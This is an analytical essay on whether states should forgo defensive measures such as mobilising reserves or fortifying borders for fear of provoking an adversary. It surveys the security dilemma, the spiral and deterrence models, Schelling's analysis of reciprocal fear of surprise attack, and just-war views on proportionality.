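# Whether fear of provoking an adversary justifies forgoing defensive measures

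## The choice a threatened state faces

Governments and alliances sometimes forgo a defensive measure because they expect it to make a rival more dangerous. This concern has arisen over armies, fortified borders and missile interceptors, and recently over the security of AI laboratories.

Suppose satellite photographs show a neighbour moving sixty thousand troops up to a shared border. The neighbour calls it an exercise. The threatened state has a small standing army and a large reserve that takes ten days to call up, arm and move into position. Its government has to decide whether to mobilise the reserve before it knows what the neighbour intends. If the neighbour means to attack, every day of waiting helps the attack succeed. If the neighbour is itself afraid, or has not made up its mind, mobilising may push it towards war.

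A protective measure is a step whose stated purpose is to make an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful. Examples include mobilising the reserve, fortifying a border, deploying interceptors and securing computer systems. The purpose is only "stated" because an army that can defend a border can often attack across it, and the neighbour has only the government's word for which it intends.

A provocation is an act that makes an adversary more willing to fight or escalate, whatever the actor intended. Whether the adversary protests therefore does not establish whether a measure provoked it. Mobilisation can provoke and deter at once. *Provocation, Bargaining, and War* (Cho, Haynes and Yoder, 2024) starts from two findings that scholars usually treat separately: mobilising troops can signal resolve, and it can also arouse emotions in the other side's leaders and public that raise their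 resolve. In the paper's formal model, provocation can make the signal more credible, which suggests that a government cannot always remove the danger of a mobilisation and keep its usefulness.

### Ways of forgoing a measure

A government that decides against open, full and immediate mobilisation still has several courses left.

- It can refuse outright, leave the reserve at home and rely on diplomacy. It then gives up all of the protection and gives the neighbour nothing new to react to.
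- It can delay, and mobilise only if clearer signs of attack appear. This depends on surviving the wait. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that states able to withstand a surprise attack need not act on the first ambiguous sign of menace, and can even mobilise once war has begun. Britain after the Napoleonic Wars had that margin, and Austria, with strong powers all round it, did not.
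- It can mobilise in secret. If the secret holds, the state has its protection and draws no reaction, but a hidden force cannot discourage an attacker who does not know about it. If the secret gets out, a precaution looks like preparation for a surprise attack.
- It can do less: call up anti-aircraft crews and engineers, say, and leave the tank units in barracks.
- It can offer to trade the measure for a matching limit, staying unmobilised if the neighbour pulls its troops back. Jervis's reasoning was that each side would give up the power to take advantage of the other if the other did the same, and would want to keep that power otherwise. Governments do not always think of this option. He cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on rival railway building near the Persian–Afghan border, which compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and never mentioned the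 possibility that neither would.

An argument against one of these courses may not apply to the others. Evidence that outright refusal encourages invasion, for instance, does little to show that a two-day delay or a partial call-up would do the same.

### Four reactions that governments fear

The most urgent fear is that the adversary will attack before the measure takes effect. On the third day of a ten-day mobilisation, the neighbour can see that its advantage will last only another week. It might strike because it believes the reserve is about to attack (pre-emption), or because it expects to be in a worse position later (preventive war). Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, hypothesises that the risk of war rises with the advantage of mobilising or striking first. He adds that this advantage also tempts states that simply want to win. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*,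 writes that a strike is especially likely when a state believes that it can win now, that its military position is getting worse, and that diplomacy offers little.

To show that a defensive measure caused an attack or brought it forward, a historian would need the adversary's own papers to show that its leaders had not decided to attack, or had planned to attack later, and changed their minds when they learned of the measure. The fact that an attack followed the measure proves very little by itself. States mobilise when an attack looks near, so attacks would often follow mobilisations even if mobilising had no effect on the adversary.

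A counter-build is slower. The neighbour raises more divisions, or buys artillery that can reach the reserve's assembly points, and the defender spends more, perhaps without becoming any safer. Researchers can often establish from budgets, procurement decisions and weapon designs that a programme began after the defensive measure and that its engineers designed it to defeat that measure. They also have to show that the adversary would not have bought the weapons anyway, which is much harder. Jervis (2001) warned in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the same hostile behaviour can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and that behaviour by itself rarely reveals which. He directed scholars to the archives but did not promise that they would find a clear answer there.

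A threatened state may also fear that a defensive measure will harden the adversary's will to fight. *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang 2019) explains why this effect is hard to detect. Nobody can observe resolve directly, so a public that supports war after an incident may have been willing all along but lacked an occasion to show it. Crises with a provocative act also differ from those without one in other ways, such as how much is at stake. And people may have learned something true about their opponent from the act, such as how far its ambitions reach, in which case they are responding to that information rather than to the injury. Convincing evidence would therefore compare willingness to fight among similar people, only some of whom learn of the measure. The study made this kind of comparison with survey scenarios, but these involved an attack and a fatal collision between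 military aircraft. A reserve army in its own trenches is milder, so results about threats and violence apply to it only by analogy.

The last fear is that the adversary will use the measure as a pretext. In this case its leaders have already decided on war and want a reason to give their public, their allies and neutral states. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that provocation may underlie the norms about what counts as a *casus belli*, an event that justifies going to war, since governments claiming one so often cite something their opponent did. Signs of a pretext would include war plans that predate the measure, private discussions in which leaders barely mention it, and a new grievance once the defender removes the source of the old one. A pretext is not evidence of provocation as defined above, because the measure did not make the leaders more willing to fight. The pretext can still do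 damage if it wins over an ally or a doubtful public. But a government that forgoes the measure to deny its adversary a pretext must consider how easily the adversary could find another.

### The security dilemma

A genuinely defensive measure can still frighten a peaceful neighbour. John Herz (1950) named this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to worry about attack. They acquire power to escape the power of others, which makes the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and the cycle starts again. Jervis's 1978 article contrasts this with life inside a state, where a householder can put bars on the windows and alarm only burglars. A state that arms also alarms peaceful neighbours, partly because many weapons serve attack as well as defence. Knowing that a neighbour is friendly today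 does not remove the problem, since its government or its aims may change.

Jervis set out the logic with two games. In the Stag Hunt, a group of hunters can catch a stag and all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but any one of them can run off after a rabbit and leave the others with nothing. Put "hold back" for staying at the post and "mobilise" for chasing the rabbit, and each state ranks the outcomes like this, best first:

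1. both hold back
2. it mobilises alone
3. both mobilise
4. it holds back alone

In a Stag Hunt, both states most prefer mutual restraint, but both may still mobilise because each fears holding back while the other mobilises, the worst outcome for it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each state most prefers to be the only one mobilised, and mutual restraint comes second. If the two sides play a Prisoner's Dilemma only once, mobilising is the better choice whatever the other does. Repeated play improves the chances of restraint.

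Jervis thought the dilemma depends most on how much harm a state would suffer in the fourth outcome, where it holds back alone. A state that could survive that mistake has time to watch what the other side does before responding, but one that a single surprise attack could destroy may have to mobilise on a suspicion, even against a neighbour it mostly trusts.

A security dilemma exists only where both sides prefer the existing situation to the costs and risks of expanding, so a conflict with a government bent on conquest is not one. Jervis's study of the Cold War also describes a "deep" version, in which both sides would settle for safety but no arrangement can give it to both. If each feels safe only with the larger army, reassurance (limits, disclosures or promises meant to show that a measure is not preparation for attack) will not help, however sincere.

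### Denial and punishment

A mobilised reserve might also prevent the war through deterrence, which strategists divide into two kinds. Deterrence by denial means convincing an adversary that its attack will not succeed without losses far beyond what it would accept, for example by digging in reservists along the border. Deterrence by punishment means threatening unacceptable harm afterwards, for example by aiming missiles at the neighbour's capital. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a lecture text on nuclear deterrence, refers readers to Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) for the distinction.

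Most protective measures belong with denial, so their supporters tend to call them harmless, on the grounds that defences such as trenches hurt only those who attack them. The distinction is less clear in practice. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that this and similar divisions have often confused as much as they clarified, and have obscured how deterrence works as a whole. The border case partly supports this criticism. A reserve strong enough to stop an invasion may also be strong enough to counter-attack, and a neighbour will consider both possibilities when it plans.

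### Two models and their opposite advice

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis (1976) described two models of how wars start. In the spiral model, they start because states that want only safety read each other's precautions as threats, whereas in the deterrence model they start because an aggressor doubts the defender's strength or will. (Jervis wrote simply of "deterrence". The longer label distinguishes his model from deterrence theory in general, which does not assume that the adversary is an aggressor.) In a 1988 article, he linked the spiral model to the First World War and the deterrence model to the Second, but conceded that neither war fits its model very well.

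The models overlap with the concepts already described but are not identical to them. A security dilemma can produce a spiral even when both sides see their situation accurately, so one set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes uses the term "spiral model" only for conflicts driven by misperception.

We can now apply each model to the troops at the border, given that the neighbour has also announced that it will treat any mobilisation as a hostile act.

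On the deterrence model, the neighbour is testing the government's resolve. It assumes that the government has guessed its aims, so it will take restraint as a sign of fear. If the government does not call up the reserve, the next demand will be larger. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Spiral Model vs Deterrence Model* (2017) adds that when the government finally decides to stand firm, the neighbour no longer believes its warnings, goes too far and starts a war. On this model, the government should therefore mobilise now, where the neighbour can see it.

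On the spiral model, the neighbour is frightened, its sixty thousand troops are a precaution, and its announcement is roughly accurate. If the government mobilises, it will confirm the neighbour's fears, and the neighbour will send more troops. The government, sure of its own good intentions, will see those reinforcements as unprovoked malice and send more troops in response. It should therefore hold the reserve back and seek an agreement.

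The photographs, the troop numbers and the warning are the same in both accounts, and only the neighbour differs. This is why Jervis described the long quarrel between the two camps as more a disagreement about the intentions of particular states than a clash of theories. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout turns that disagreement into questions a government can try to answer. Is the other state an aggressor, and does it think of itself as one? An aggressor that sincerely believes itself wronged may react to firmness much as a frightened state would. Are its claims legitimate, at least in its own eyes? How strong is it? Would a concession give it assets that let it demand more? The handout also allows for cases in which threats and concessions would both work, or both fail, and in those cases choosing between the models does not settle which policy to adopt.

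Jervis judged that states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it, partly because leaders with peaceful intentions assume that those intentions are obvious to everyone. He quotes the former US defence official Richard Perle, who held that a country unsure of Soviet intentions should build up its arms, because it would lose only money if the Soviet Union proved peaceful. In the spiral model, however, the build-up can also turn a peaceful rival into a hostile one. Yet rising tension does not prove that a spiral is under way. Hostility between the United States and Japan grew throughout the 1930s, but in Jervis's reading the escalation mostly revealed aims that were incompatible from the start. He advised states to combine firmness with reassurance, so that their policies would not fail disastrously if they had misjudged the adversary, but he admitted that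 neither officials nor academics had fully worked out how to do this.

There are three views on whether a threatened state should take a defensive measure that may provoke its adversary. Some hold that it should take the measure whatever the adversary says, because an aggressor will exploit weakness and can easily find an excuse. Others would hold back, because a measure likely to frighten or enrage the adversary can leave the state in more danger than before. A third group would judge each measure separately, by how much protection it adds, what reaction it is likely to draw, and whether changing its size, timing or openness would improve the balance between protection and risk.

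## The case for taking protective steps whatever the adversary says

People who would call up the reserve despite the neighbour's warning can accept that the neighbour may react badly. They hold that its objections should not decide the matter, because a state that means harm will object to anything that makes the harm more difficult. The Russian statesman Sergei Witte gave an optimistic version of this argument: "Preparation for war does not make war inevitable." He thought that prudent preparation, together with a wise policy, would prevent war for all but the gravest reasons. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev uses the remark as an epigraph in *Military Threats* and notes that Witte made it just before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05.

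### Weakness invites attack

Suppose the neighbour wants a port. In Slantchev's basic model, its expected gain from war is (1 − p)v − c, where v is the port's value to the neighbour, c is the neighbour's cost of war, and p is the defender's chance of winning. If the port is worth 100, war would cost 40, and the neighbour has a 70% chance of beating an unmobilised defender, attacking is worth 30. If the reserve cuts that chance to 30%, attacking is worth −10, and the neighbour does better to leave the port alone.

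Much current writing on Russia follows this reasoning. *Through Audacity And Arms*, an article on European strategy, argues that Russia has acted recklessly because nobody seemed willing to stand up to it, and that it often backs down once others expose its weakness. An analysis from Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, predicts that Russia will attack another neighbour after rebuilding its forces. It supports destroying Russian military capacity partly because the more Russia has to rebuild, the later the next attack will come, even if Russia's intentions don't change.

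The argument depends on the adversary being willing to attack if the odds are good, and judging those odds roughly as the defender intends. Adversaries often don't judge them that way. In *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), Jervis describes a British dispute of the 1930s over how to deter Hitler. Churchill wanted a much larger army. Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister coordinating defence, thought economic stability impressed potential aggressors more than the number of battalions, and that preserving it meant holding down military spending. Both believed weakness would tempt Hitler, but they disagreed about what he would see as weakness, and neither camp tried as hard as it might have to find out.

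An aggressor may also expect the defender to fight but think the war will be short, as Germany did in 1939 and Japan in 1941. Or it may understand the threat and accept the consequences. American officials in the 1960s worked hard to make their threats against North Vietnam believable, but according to Jervis, the main problem was that the North preferred the threatened war to giving up reunification.

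Whether Russia would go on to attack other states is disputed. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2026), in *Follow-up to 'Ukraine – the delusions of the warmongers'*, argues that Europeans have exaggerated the Russian threat to justify more rearmament than they need. The critic he is answering thinks the West has good reason to fear that Russia will "continue expanding if not opposed". Russian strategists also use the deterrence argument, with Russia as the defender. *From Restraining to Deterring* (2024) proposes replacing the usual Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie* (restraining), with *ustrashenie*, which means putting fear into a potential aggressor.

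### The veto argument

Now suppose the neighbour learns that the government will not mobilise its reserve if anyone calls mobilisation a hostile act. The neighbour loses almost nothing by saying so and gets a weakly defended border. Both a frightened neighbour and a predatory one would say it, so the government can no longer learn anything from the statement. When the government later considers minefields or air-defence radar, the neighbour objects to those too, because objecting worked last time, and it ends up deciding which defences the government may have.

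The government does not have to give way every time for this to happen. In Slantchev's basic model, a challenger whose demand succeeds gains v, and one that has to back down loses some reputation, a. If the defender yields with probability q, and there is no risk of war, making the demand pays whenever

qv > (1 − q)a.

With a one-in-five chance that the defender yields, the demand is worth making if the prize matters to the challenger more than four times as much as the embarrassment of backing down. Similarly, in one of Slantchev's simulations of a fuller model, the challenger starts a crisis in more than 80% of cases, even though power is evenly balanced, war would be very damaging for the challenger, and the defender gives way only about a fifth of the time. These figures do not transfer to the neighbour, who is objecting to a defensive measure rather than demanding a disputed good, but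 the same logic applies as long as the neighbour loses little by objecting or by dropping the objection.

It is less certain that giving way once leads to more objections. Jervis wrote that scholars knew remarkably little about how a reputation for resolve forms, how fast it fades, or whether it belongs to a leader, a regime or a country. He did think that others would probably expect a state that had retreated once to retreat again in a very similar situation. The veto argument is therefore most convincing when an adversary objects repeatedly to the same sort of measure. It gives much weaker support to the claim that forgoing a radar station this year will invite an invasion elsewhere in ten years.

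The argument also assumes that the adversary objects strategically. If a neighbour protests only when it is really alarmed, a government that ignores all its protests loses useful information. Even against a cynical adversary, the argument shows only that a government should not treat an objection as an order. The government can disregard what the neighbour says about the reserve and still try to predict what the neighbour will do when it sees the reserve move.

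### The pretext argument

An aggressor looking for a pretext does not need the defender to mobilise. It can cite a border incident, a grievance about a minority or an old territorial claim. If it has no suitable pretext, it can stage one, as the SS did in 1939 when it faked a Polish attack on a German radio station at Gleiwitz. Forgoing mobilisation therefore removes one pretext and leaves the border as weak as before.

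Jervis gives an example of how easily people can produce an incident when they want the consequences. Theodore Roosevelt warned the two sides in an internal Cuban conflict that he would send troops if anyone raided American property. Both sides thought American intervention would help them, so both began harassing Americans and their property.

The argument assumes that the adversary has made up its mind for reasons unrelated to the defensive measure. Even then, a real mobilisation by the defender may help the adversary win over a reluctant ally whom a staged incident would not persuade.

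The pretext argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that weakness invites attack. If the neighbour will attack whatever the defender does, the reserve cannot deter an attack and can only help defeat one. Both arguments can apply to the same state only if its leaders pay close attention to their chances of winning and none to whether the defender has alarmed them. Some aggressors may be like that, but proof that a state is hostile does not show that its leaders think this way.

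### The danger of waiting for certainty

The reserve needs ten days to mobilise. If the neighbour can turn its exercise into an assault in three, a government that waits for proof will still need another week when the attack comes. In general, waiting is safe only when the time between unmistakable warning and attack is longer than the time the measure takes, and an adversary planning a surprise will keep the warning as short as it can. Slantchev counts a lower risk of surprise among the minimum benefits of mobilising in a crisis, along with better readiness and a better chance of winning. The government gets these benefits even if the neighbour ignores the signal.

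Just-war theorists face a similar problem with the rule that war must be a last resort. Michael Walzer objected that nobody ever reaches the last resort, because there is always another diplomatic note or meeting to try. Thomas Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), answers that the rule should not be read so literally. In Hurka's view, each further attempt at diplomacy has some probability of success and does some harm if it fails, possibly a bloodier war later. He was writing about the decision to fight, but the same test works for the decision to mobilise. The government should ask what another day of talks is likely to achieve and what it will lose if the talks fail.

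This argument assumes less about the adversary's motives than the others do. It requires only that the adversary could attack faster than the defender could get ready, which may be true of a frightened state as well as a greedy one. But it also assumes that mobilising will not trigger the attack. If a neighbour sees the call-up on day one and strikes on day three because of it, the government is no better off for having started early. The argument also applies only to slow measures. If a step takes an hour, the government can usually wait for better evidence.

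### Why an adversary might believe a mobilisation

A government that is bluffing can issue a stern warning as easily as one that is ready to fight, so warnings alone are weak evidence of intent. Slantchev argues that military preparations are more convincing.

- They are costly whatever happens next. Greece's ten-day mobilisation in 1974, after Turkey invaded Cyprus, reportedly cost about 650 million German marks, without counting lost working hours. A government that cares little about the dispute will not want to pay that sort of bill.
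- They change the balance of power during the crisis itself. A mobilised state is more likely to win, which makes fighting more attractive to it and less attractive to its opponent. The mobilisation therefore reveals how willing the government is to fight, and also increases that willingness.

Not all protective measures meet the second condition. Calling up reservists, fortifying positions and hardening missile silos do, because they make the defender's forces harder to destroy. Evacuating civilians fails because it makes war less terrible for the defender without changing the attacker's chances of victory. A larger military budget also fails, because it has no effect until the crisis is over.

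Slantchev's main historical example of a successful threat is the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain and France confronted each other over the upper Nile. Britain mobilised its fleet, and France, which could not match it at sea, gave way. But his model also predicts that a credible threat can fail. When a British squadron reached the Chinese island of Chou-shan in 1840, its commander let a local official inspect a 74-gun warship. The official acknowledged its power but said he still had to fight.

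The findings only partly support the view that a state should protect itself whatever the adversary says. Slantchev concludes that token forces rarely coerce anyone. He agrees with the historian Donald Kagan that Pericles' defensive strategy could not deter Sparta, because Athens was threatening a war that carried little risk for the Spartans. A rich or powerful state can mobilise a small force so cheaply that it might well be bluffing, so it may have to send far more than the dispute seems to warrant. In 1994, Haiti's military rulers gave in only when 61 American aircraft were already in the air. Slantchev accepts that sending a large force can look like aggression even when the state only wants to prove its resolve, and he finds that crises become less stable when every state is more heavily armed.

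A more basic limit is that Slantchev's model treats each side's underlying preferences as fixed. Mobilisation can change the neighbour's chances of winning and its beliefs, but it cannot make the neighbour angry enough to want war more. The model therefore leaves out much of what people mean by provocation, including the effect on resolve that Cho and colleagues include in theirs. It explains how preparations can deter, but a government cannot use it to judge whether they will do more to deter its neighbour or to enrage it.

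### Who answers for the aggressor's response

Supporters of protective measures also make a moral argument. If a government calls up its reserves and a neighbour responds by invading, the neighbour chose to invade and had no right to. On this view, the neighbour is responsible for the deaths, and the defender need not count them as a reason against mobilising.

Hurka examines the general form of this claim. Under just-war theory's proportionality condition, a war, or an act in war, is wrong if the harm it causes is excessive compared with the relevant good. Hurka asks whether harms that result from someone else's wrongful choice count in full. Some of his examples suggest that they do not. If a man defends himself and his frustrated attacker then assaults weaker victims, the self-defence was still permissible. If enemy fanatics with no moral excuse will respond to a just war with suicide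 attacks, it is hard to believe that their own deaths could make the war disproportionate.

Yet Hurka rejects the view that an enemy's wrongful choices always cancel the defender's responsibility. An enemy's resistance to a just war is wrongful, so on that view the defender would not have to count any of the war's harms, and the proportionality condition would forbid nothing. In his example, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 gave NATO a just cause to fight. On this view, NATO's choice to fight would have been unobjectionable even if it had known that nuclear war would follow, which Hurka finds very hard to accept.

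One compromise Hurka considers would discount a harm only if the victim made the wrongful choice, or if the choice merely increased the harm from something the defender had already done, as when a government fails to repair water plants that its enemy bombed. A government that mobilises could not use this compromise to discount the harm from an invasion launched in response, because the invasion would be a new source of harm, like the Soviet nuclear response in the 1968 example. Hurka does not settle on any of these views, and he thinks the opposite extreme, on which every harm counts no matter who chose it, may even be correct.

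Bazargan (2012), in *Proportionality, Territorial Occupation, and Enabled Terrorism*, finds it implausible either that harms committed by others never count or that they always count in full. Suppose ten innocent people can be saved either by killing one innocent person or by doing something that will lead somebody else to kill a million. If harms committed by others never counted, the second option would be required. But if they always counted in full, the war against Nazi Germany might have been disproportionate, because the Allies could have avoided Germany's wartime atrocities against them by giving in to its demands. Counting such harms in full would also create a moral version of the veto, because victims would have less right to resist an aggressor who was prepared to carry out worse reprisals.

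Bazargan has some sympathy with partial discounting, which seems the natural middle course, but he argues that it is not available to anyone with a special duty to protect the victims. If the police release and arm one serial killer because she is likely to hunt down a worse one, they cannot give her later murders less weight on the grounds that she chose to commit them, since preventing murders is their job. Bazargan applies this to armies occupying foreign territory, and derives their duty from the one that any political authority owes its population. It seems to follow that a government could not discount the deaths of its own citizens in an attack that its mobilisation provoked. The aggressor would be no less guilty, because in Bazargan's view responsibility is not a fixed quantity that the parties divide between them.

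The moral argument also assumes that the adversary's response would be wrongful and without excuse. A neighbour that invades to take a port fits that description. One that attacks because it mistakenly believes the reserve is about to cross the border has at least a partial excuse, so the case for putting all the blame on it is weaker.

A government has a duty to protect its citizens' lives even when the blame for a conflict is clear, because an invasion kills them whoever is in the wrong. The government therefore has to compare the likely deaths if it mobilises with the likely deaths if it waits, counting those an aggressor would inflict in both cases. This duty does not automatically favour restraint, since leaving the border undefended can also get people killed.

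## The case for holding back

Anyone who opposes calling up the reserves has to explain how a weaker army could make a country safer. The usual answer is that a neighbour may be undecided about war, and seeing a call-up could lead it to attack. It might do so out of fear, because its chances of winning are about to get worse, because its leaders are already desperate, or because backing down would humiliate them.

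Few advocates of restraint think that a state should stay undefended permanently. In a 1960 essay, reprinted as *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that schemes to avert surprise attack are compatible with a national military policy, "not a renunciation of it". Michaels (2022), in *Deterrence and War Initiation Decisions*, warns that adding arms can start an arms race or a spiral towards war, but he still wants governments to deter adversaries, by convincing them that even a battlefield victory would bring sanctions, diplomatic isolation and territory that is very hard to hold.

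So the objection is usually to a particular measure at a particular moment. But if a call-up is too alarming today because the neighbour has sixty thousand troops at the border, it will be just as alarming next month if they are still there. A government that delays a measure for this reason should be able to say what change it is waiting for.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and either belief gives him a reason to fire first. Moving reserves up to a border can have the same effect. The government means to defend itself, but the neighbour sees what might be the start of an attack, and the government knows this.

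It seems obvious that these fears would feed on each other until somebody fired. Schelling tested the idea mathematically in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), and found that often they would not. In his main example, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, simultaneous attack at 0 and being taken by surprise at −0.5. Each side also has some known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or accident. If the neighbour puts the government's chance at 20%, then

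- holding back is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7
- attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4

and the neighbour holds back. At 60%, the figures are 0.1 and 0.2, and it attacks. The switch comes at 50%, or more generally at 1 − h, where a successful surprise is worth h and being surprised is worth −h. Below that point, the fear of being feared adds nothing, because both sides can see that neither has enough reason to shoot. If the danger from either side passes the point, both attack at once.

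Fear builds up gradually if the two sides are nervous instead of calculating, since each one's nervousness frightens the other. It can also build up between calm governments that rely on imperfect warning systems. A radar crew can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other. When the risk of attack rises, a sensible government tells its crews to demand less proof. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its neighbour demands less proof too. Schelling found that if two sides were equally unlikely to attack on purpose, had to have identical warning systems, and did not value a successful surprise above peace, both could be better off with no warning systems at all. This is a strong example for advocates of restraint, because a warning system threatens nobody by itself.

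The best reply also comes from Schelling's model. A call-up may raise the neighbour's estimate of the chance of attack from 20% to 55%, which by itself would be enough to make it strike. But reservists in trenches also make a surprise attack on them less rewarding. If they reduce its value from 0.5 to 0.2, while being surprised is still worth −0.5 to the neighbour, the chance of attack above which the neighbour would strike rises from 50% to about 62%. Its estimate of 55% is now below that level, so it holds back. Schelling also noted that worrying about surprise attack can reverse the usual case for disarmament, since a low limit on missiles, for example, might leave a state with too few to retaliate after a first strike.

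His remedies therefore go well beyond having fewer weapons. A state can visibly reduce its own ability to attack by surprise, or even pay to improve its rival's warning system so that it gives fewer false alarms. The government at the border could leave its bridging equipment in the depots and invite the neighbour's observers to see it there. An agreement to react more slowly to a warning would be harder to enforce, because nobody can inspect in advance how long officers will wait to be sure the warning is real.

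### The closing window

A neighbour that is certain the government will never attack may still strike, because a defensive measure can take away an advantage the neighbour has now. Suppose the government announces a line of fortifications that will take two years to build. An attempt to seize the port would have a 60% chance of success today but only 30% once the line is finished. As before, the port is worth 100 to the neighbour, which would lose 40 in any war. Attacking today is therefore worth 20 on average, and attacking after the line is finished is worth −10.

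Those figures don't yet explain why the fortifications would cause a war, since attacking was also worth 20 before the announcement. Peace must have been worth more. Suppose the government, fearing an attack, lets the neighbour's ships use the port cheaply, and the neighbour values this arrangement at 25 if it lasts. The neighbour then prefers peace. But once the line is finished, the government will have no reason to be generous. The neighbour can count on only two more years of cheap access, worth perhaps 5, so it now prefers to attack. The government can promise to keep the port open, but the neighbour will have no way to enforce that promise.

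Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) models a state that invests in its future strength while a rival decides whether to accept the investment, go to war before it takes effect, or "hassle" the state by using limited force to slow the investment. In 2007, for instance, Israel disabled Syria's air defences with a cyberattack and bombed a nuclear reactor that Syria was building. The government at the border might likewise lose its half-built fortifications to air strikes without being invaded.

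In Schram's model, the investing state cannot be sure how much it can build before its rival responds, or how violent the response will be. He suggests that Saddam Hussein misjudged this. After a four-day American bombing campaign in 1998, Saddam may have expected more limited strikes if he kept turning weapons inspectors away. In 2003 he faced an invasion, even though his actual pursuit of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons was limited. If that is right, a rival's window for attack can be dangerous even when the build-up that would close it is mostly imaginary. Fortifications are less alarming than such weapons, but they also close the window if they make a later attack much less likely to succeed.

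A planned defence gives the adversary a reason to attack early only if the adversary can attack before the defence is finished. If the line takes two months to build and the neighbour needs three to prepare an invasion, announcing the line gives the neighbour no usable opportunity. The government could also build in secret, if it accepts the risk of discovery, or lay minefields first. If the minefields cut the neighbour's chance of success to 40% within a few weeks, attacking will be worth nothing by the time the neighbour is ready.

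Restraint has a lasting drawback in this example too. Without fortifications, the neighbour keeps its 60% chance, and the government has to keep giving it cheap access to the port to prevent an attack. If the neighbour ever values that access at less than 20, it will attack an unfortified border. The case for holding back is therefore strongest when the defensive project is slow and conspicuous and the adversary is fairly content for now.

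### Opportunity and need

The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued in the 1980s that deterrence theory is wrong about why most leaders attack. In the theory, a hostile state watches for an opportunity and strikes when it sees one. In the cases Lebow and Stein studied, leaders more often acted out of need, because they felt strategically vulnerable or in trouble at home and thought that doing nothing would be disastrous.

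Finished fortifications make an attack worth −10, which is enough to deter a neighbour that loses nothing by staying at peace. But if its leaders think another year of peace is worth −30, perhaps because they expect a coup, they will prefer war. Egypt's decision to attack Israel in 1973 was roughly like this. According to Lebow and Stein, Egyptian leaders knew their forces were weaker and expected heavy losses, but could not tolerate the consequences of leaving Israel in control of the Sinai. They planned a limited attack and hoped outside powers would impose a ceasefire before Israel could reverse their gains.

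Threats can make such leaders more dangerous by adding to the pressure on them. In the summer of 1941, the United States and other Western powers froze Japan's assets and then cut off its oil, hoping to moderate its policy. Japan's leaders feared that they would soon be unable to continue their war in China and would be at their enemies' mercy. Michaels cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's conclusion that war was their "least repugnant alternative".

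Lebow makes a similar argument about the Cuban missile crisis. In a speech in October 1961, a senior American defence official announced that the United States knew how far ahead it was in nuclear weapons. The Kennedy administration hoped the speech would restrain the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. At a meeting in 1987, three Soviet participants told American scholars and former officials that Khrushchev had sent missiles to Cuba partly to correct the strategic imbalance, though they disagreed about how much this mattered compared with protecting Cuba. None of them mentioned the speech, so its contribution to his decision is uncertain.

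A state that has an opportunity to attack but no pressing need may do nothing. In October 1962, the United States was strong enough to overthrow the Cuban government. American leaders hesitated, Michaels notes, because they worried about world opinion, casualties, the difficulty of installing a new government and a possible Soviet move against West Berlin. This is evidence that weakness does not always invite attack. But some of those worries existed only because Cuba had defenders and a powerful ally, so a state with neither can draw little reassurance from the case.

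Much of this evidence also concerns ways of pressuring an adversary rather than defending against one. An oil embargo threatens an economy as a trench does not. Lebow's account of 1962 includes the American missiles in Turkey, which were so exposed to air attack that they were useful only for striking first or for intimidation. A government could accept everything Lebow and Stein say about threats and still fortify its border.

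Even desperate leaders need a plan that seems to offer some hope. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, repeatedly purged his military command until he found generals confident they could get round Israel's advantages in aircraft and tanks. Defences strong enough to leave no general confident might have stopped him, although Lebow and Stein would reply that leaders under enough pressure will believe in a bad plan.

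Lebow drew mainly on ten failures of deterrence and accepted that his explanations were tentative, because the same pressures may exist when deterrence succeeds. He also acknowledged that most attackers are motivated by both opportunity and fear. When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, it saw a neighbour in disarray and also feared that the neighbour would export its revolution. A government therefore cannot simply work out which type of adversary it has and follow the matching advice.

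### Honour and resolve

A threat can deter a government by making fighting more harmful to it, but Dafoe and colleagues point out that it can also make backing down more harmful. A government that gives way may damage its reputation for resolve, and may also feel dishonoured, whether or not anyone plans to exploit its retreat. If the threat adds more to the expected harm of backing down than to that of fighting, it increases the government's resolve.

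Suppose the reserve is in place, and an attack is worth −10 to the neighbour while quietly withdrawing its troops is worth 0. The neighbour withdraws. But suppose the government announces the call-up with a public ultimatum, and the neighbour's leaders would lose standing worth 15 by obeying it. Attacking is then the smaller loss, even though the defences are the same.

Cho (2018), in *Tying The Adversary's Hands*, distinguishes two ways an act can raise resolve during a crisis. It can insult or humiliate, which increases the honour at stake, or it can provoke anger, which makes people more willing to take risks. Fear, by contrast, tends to make them more cautious. Either process can affect leaders directly, or work through an angry public that makes it politically harder for them to retreat. This helps explain how a dispute over something of little value can become dangerous, since each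 side's conduct adds to what the other would lose by conceding.

The theory applies less well to protective measures than to threats. Dafoe and colleagues conclude from historical cases that incidents are more provocative when they seem aggressive, harmful, disrespectful, explicit, public and deliberate, and especially when somebody dies. Physical harm is not essential. In the 1790s, a French demand for bribes from American diplomats infuriated Americans and increased support for a strong military. But calling up reserves who stay on their own side of the border involves no deaths or demands, so it is less likely to provoke a neighbour unless its leaders have staked their prestige on preventing the call-up.

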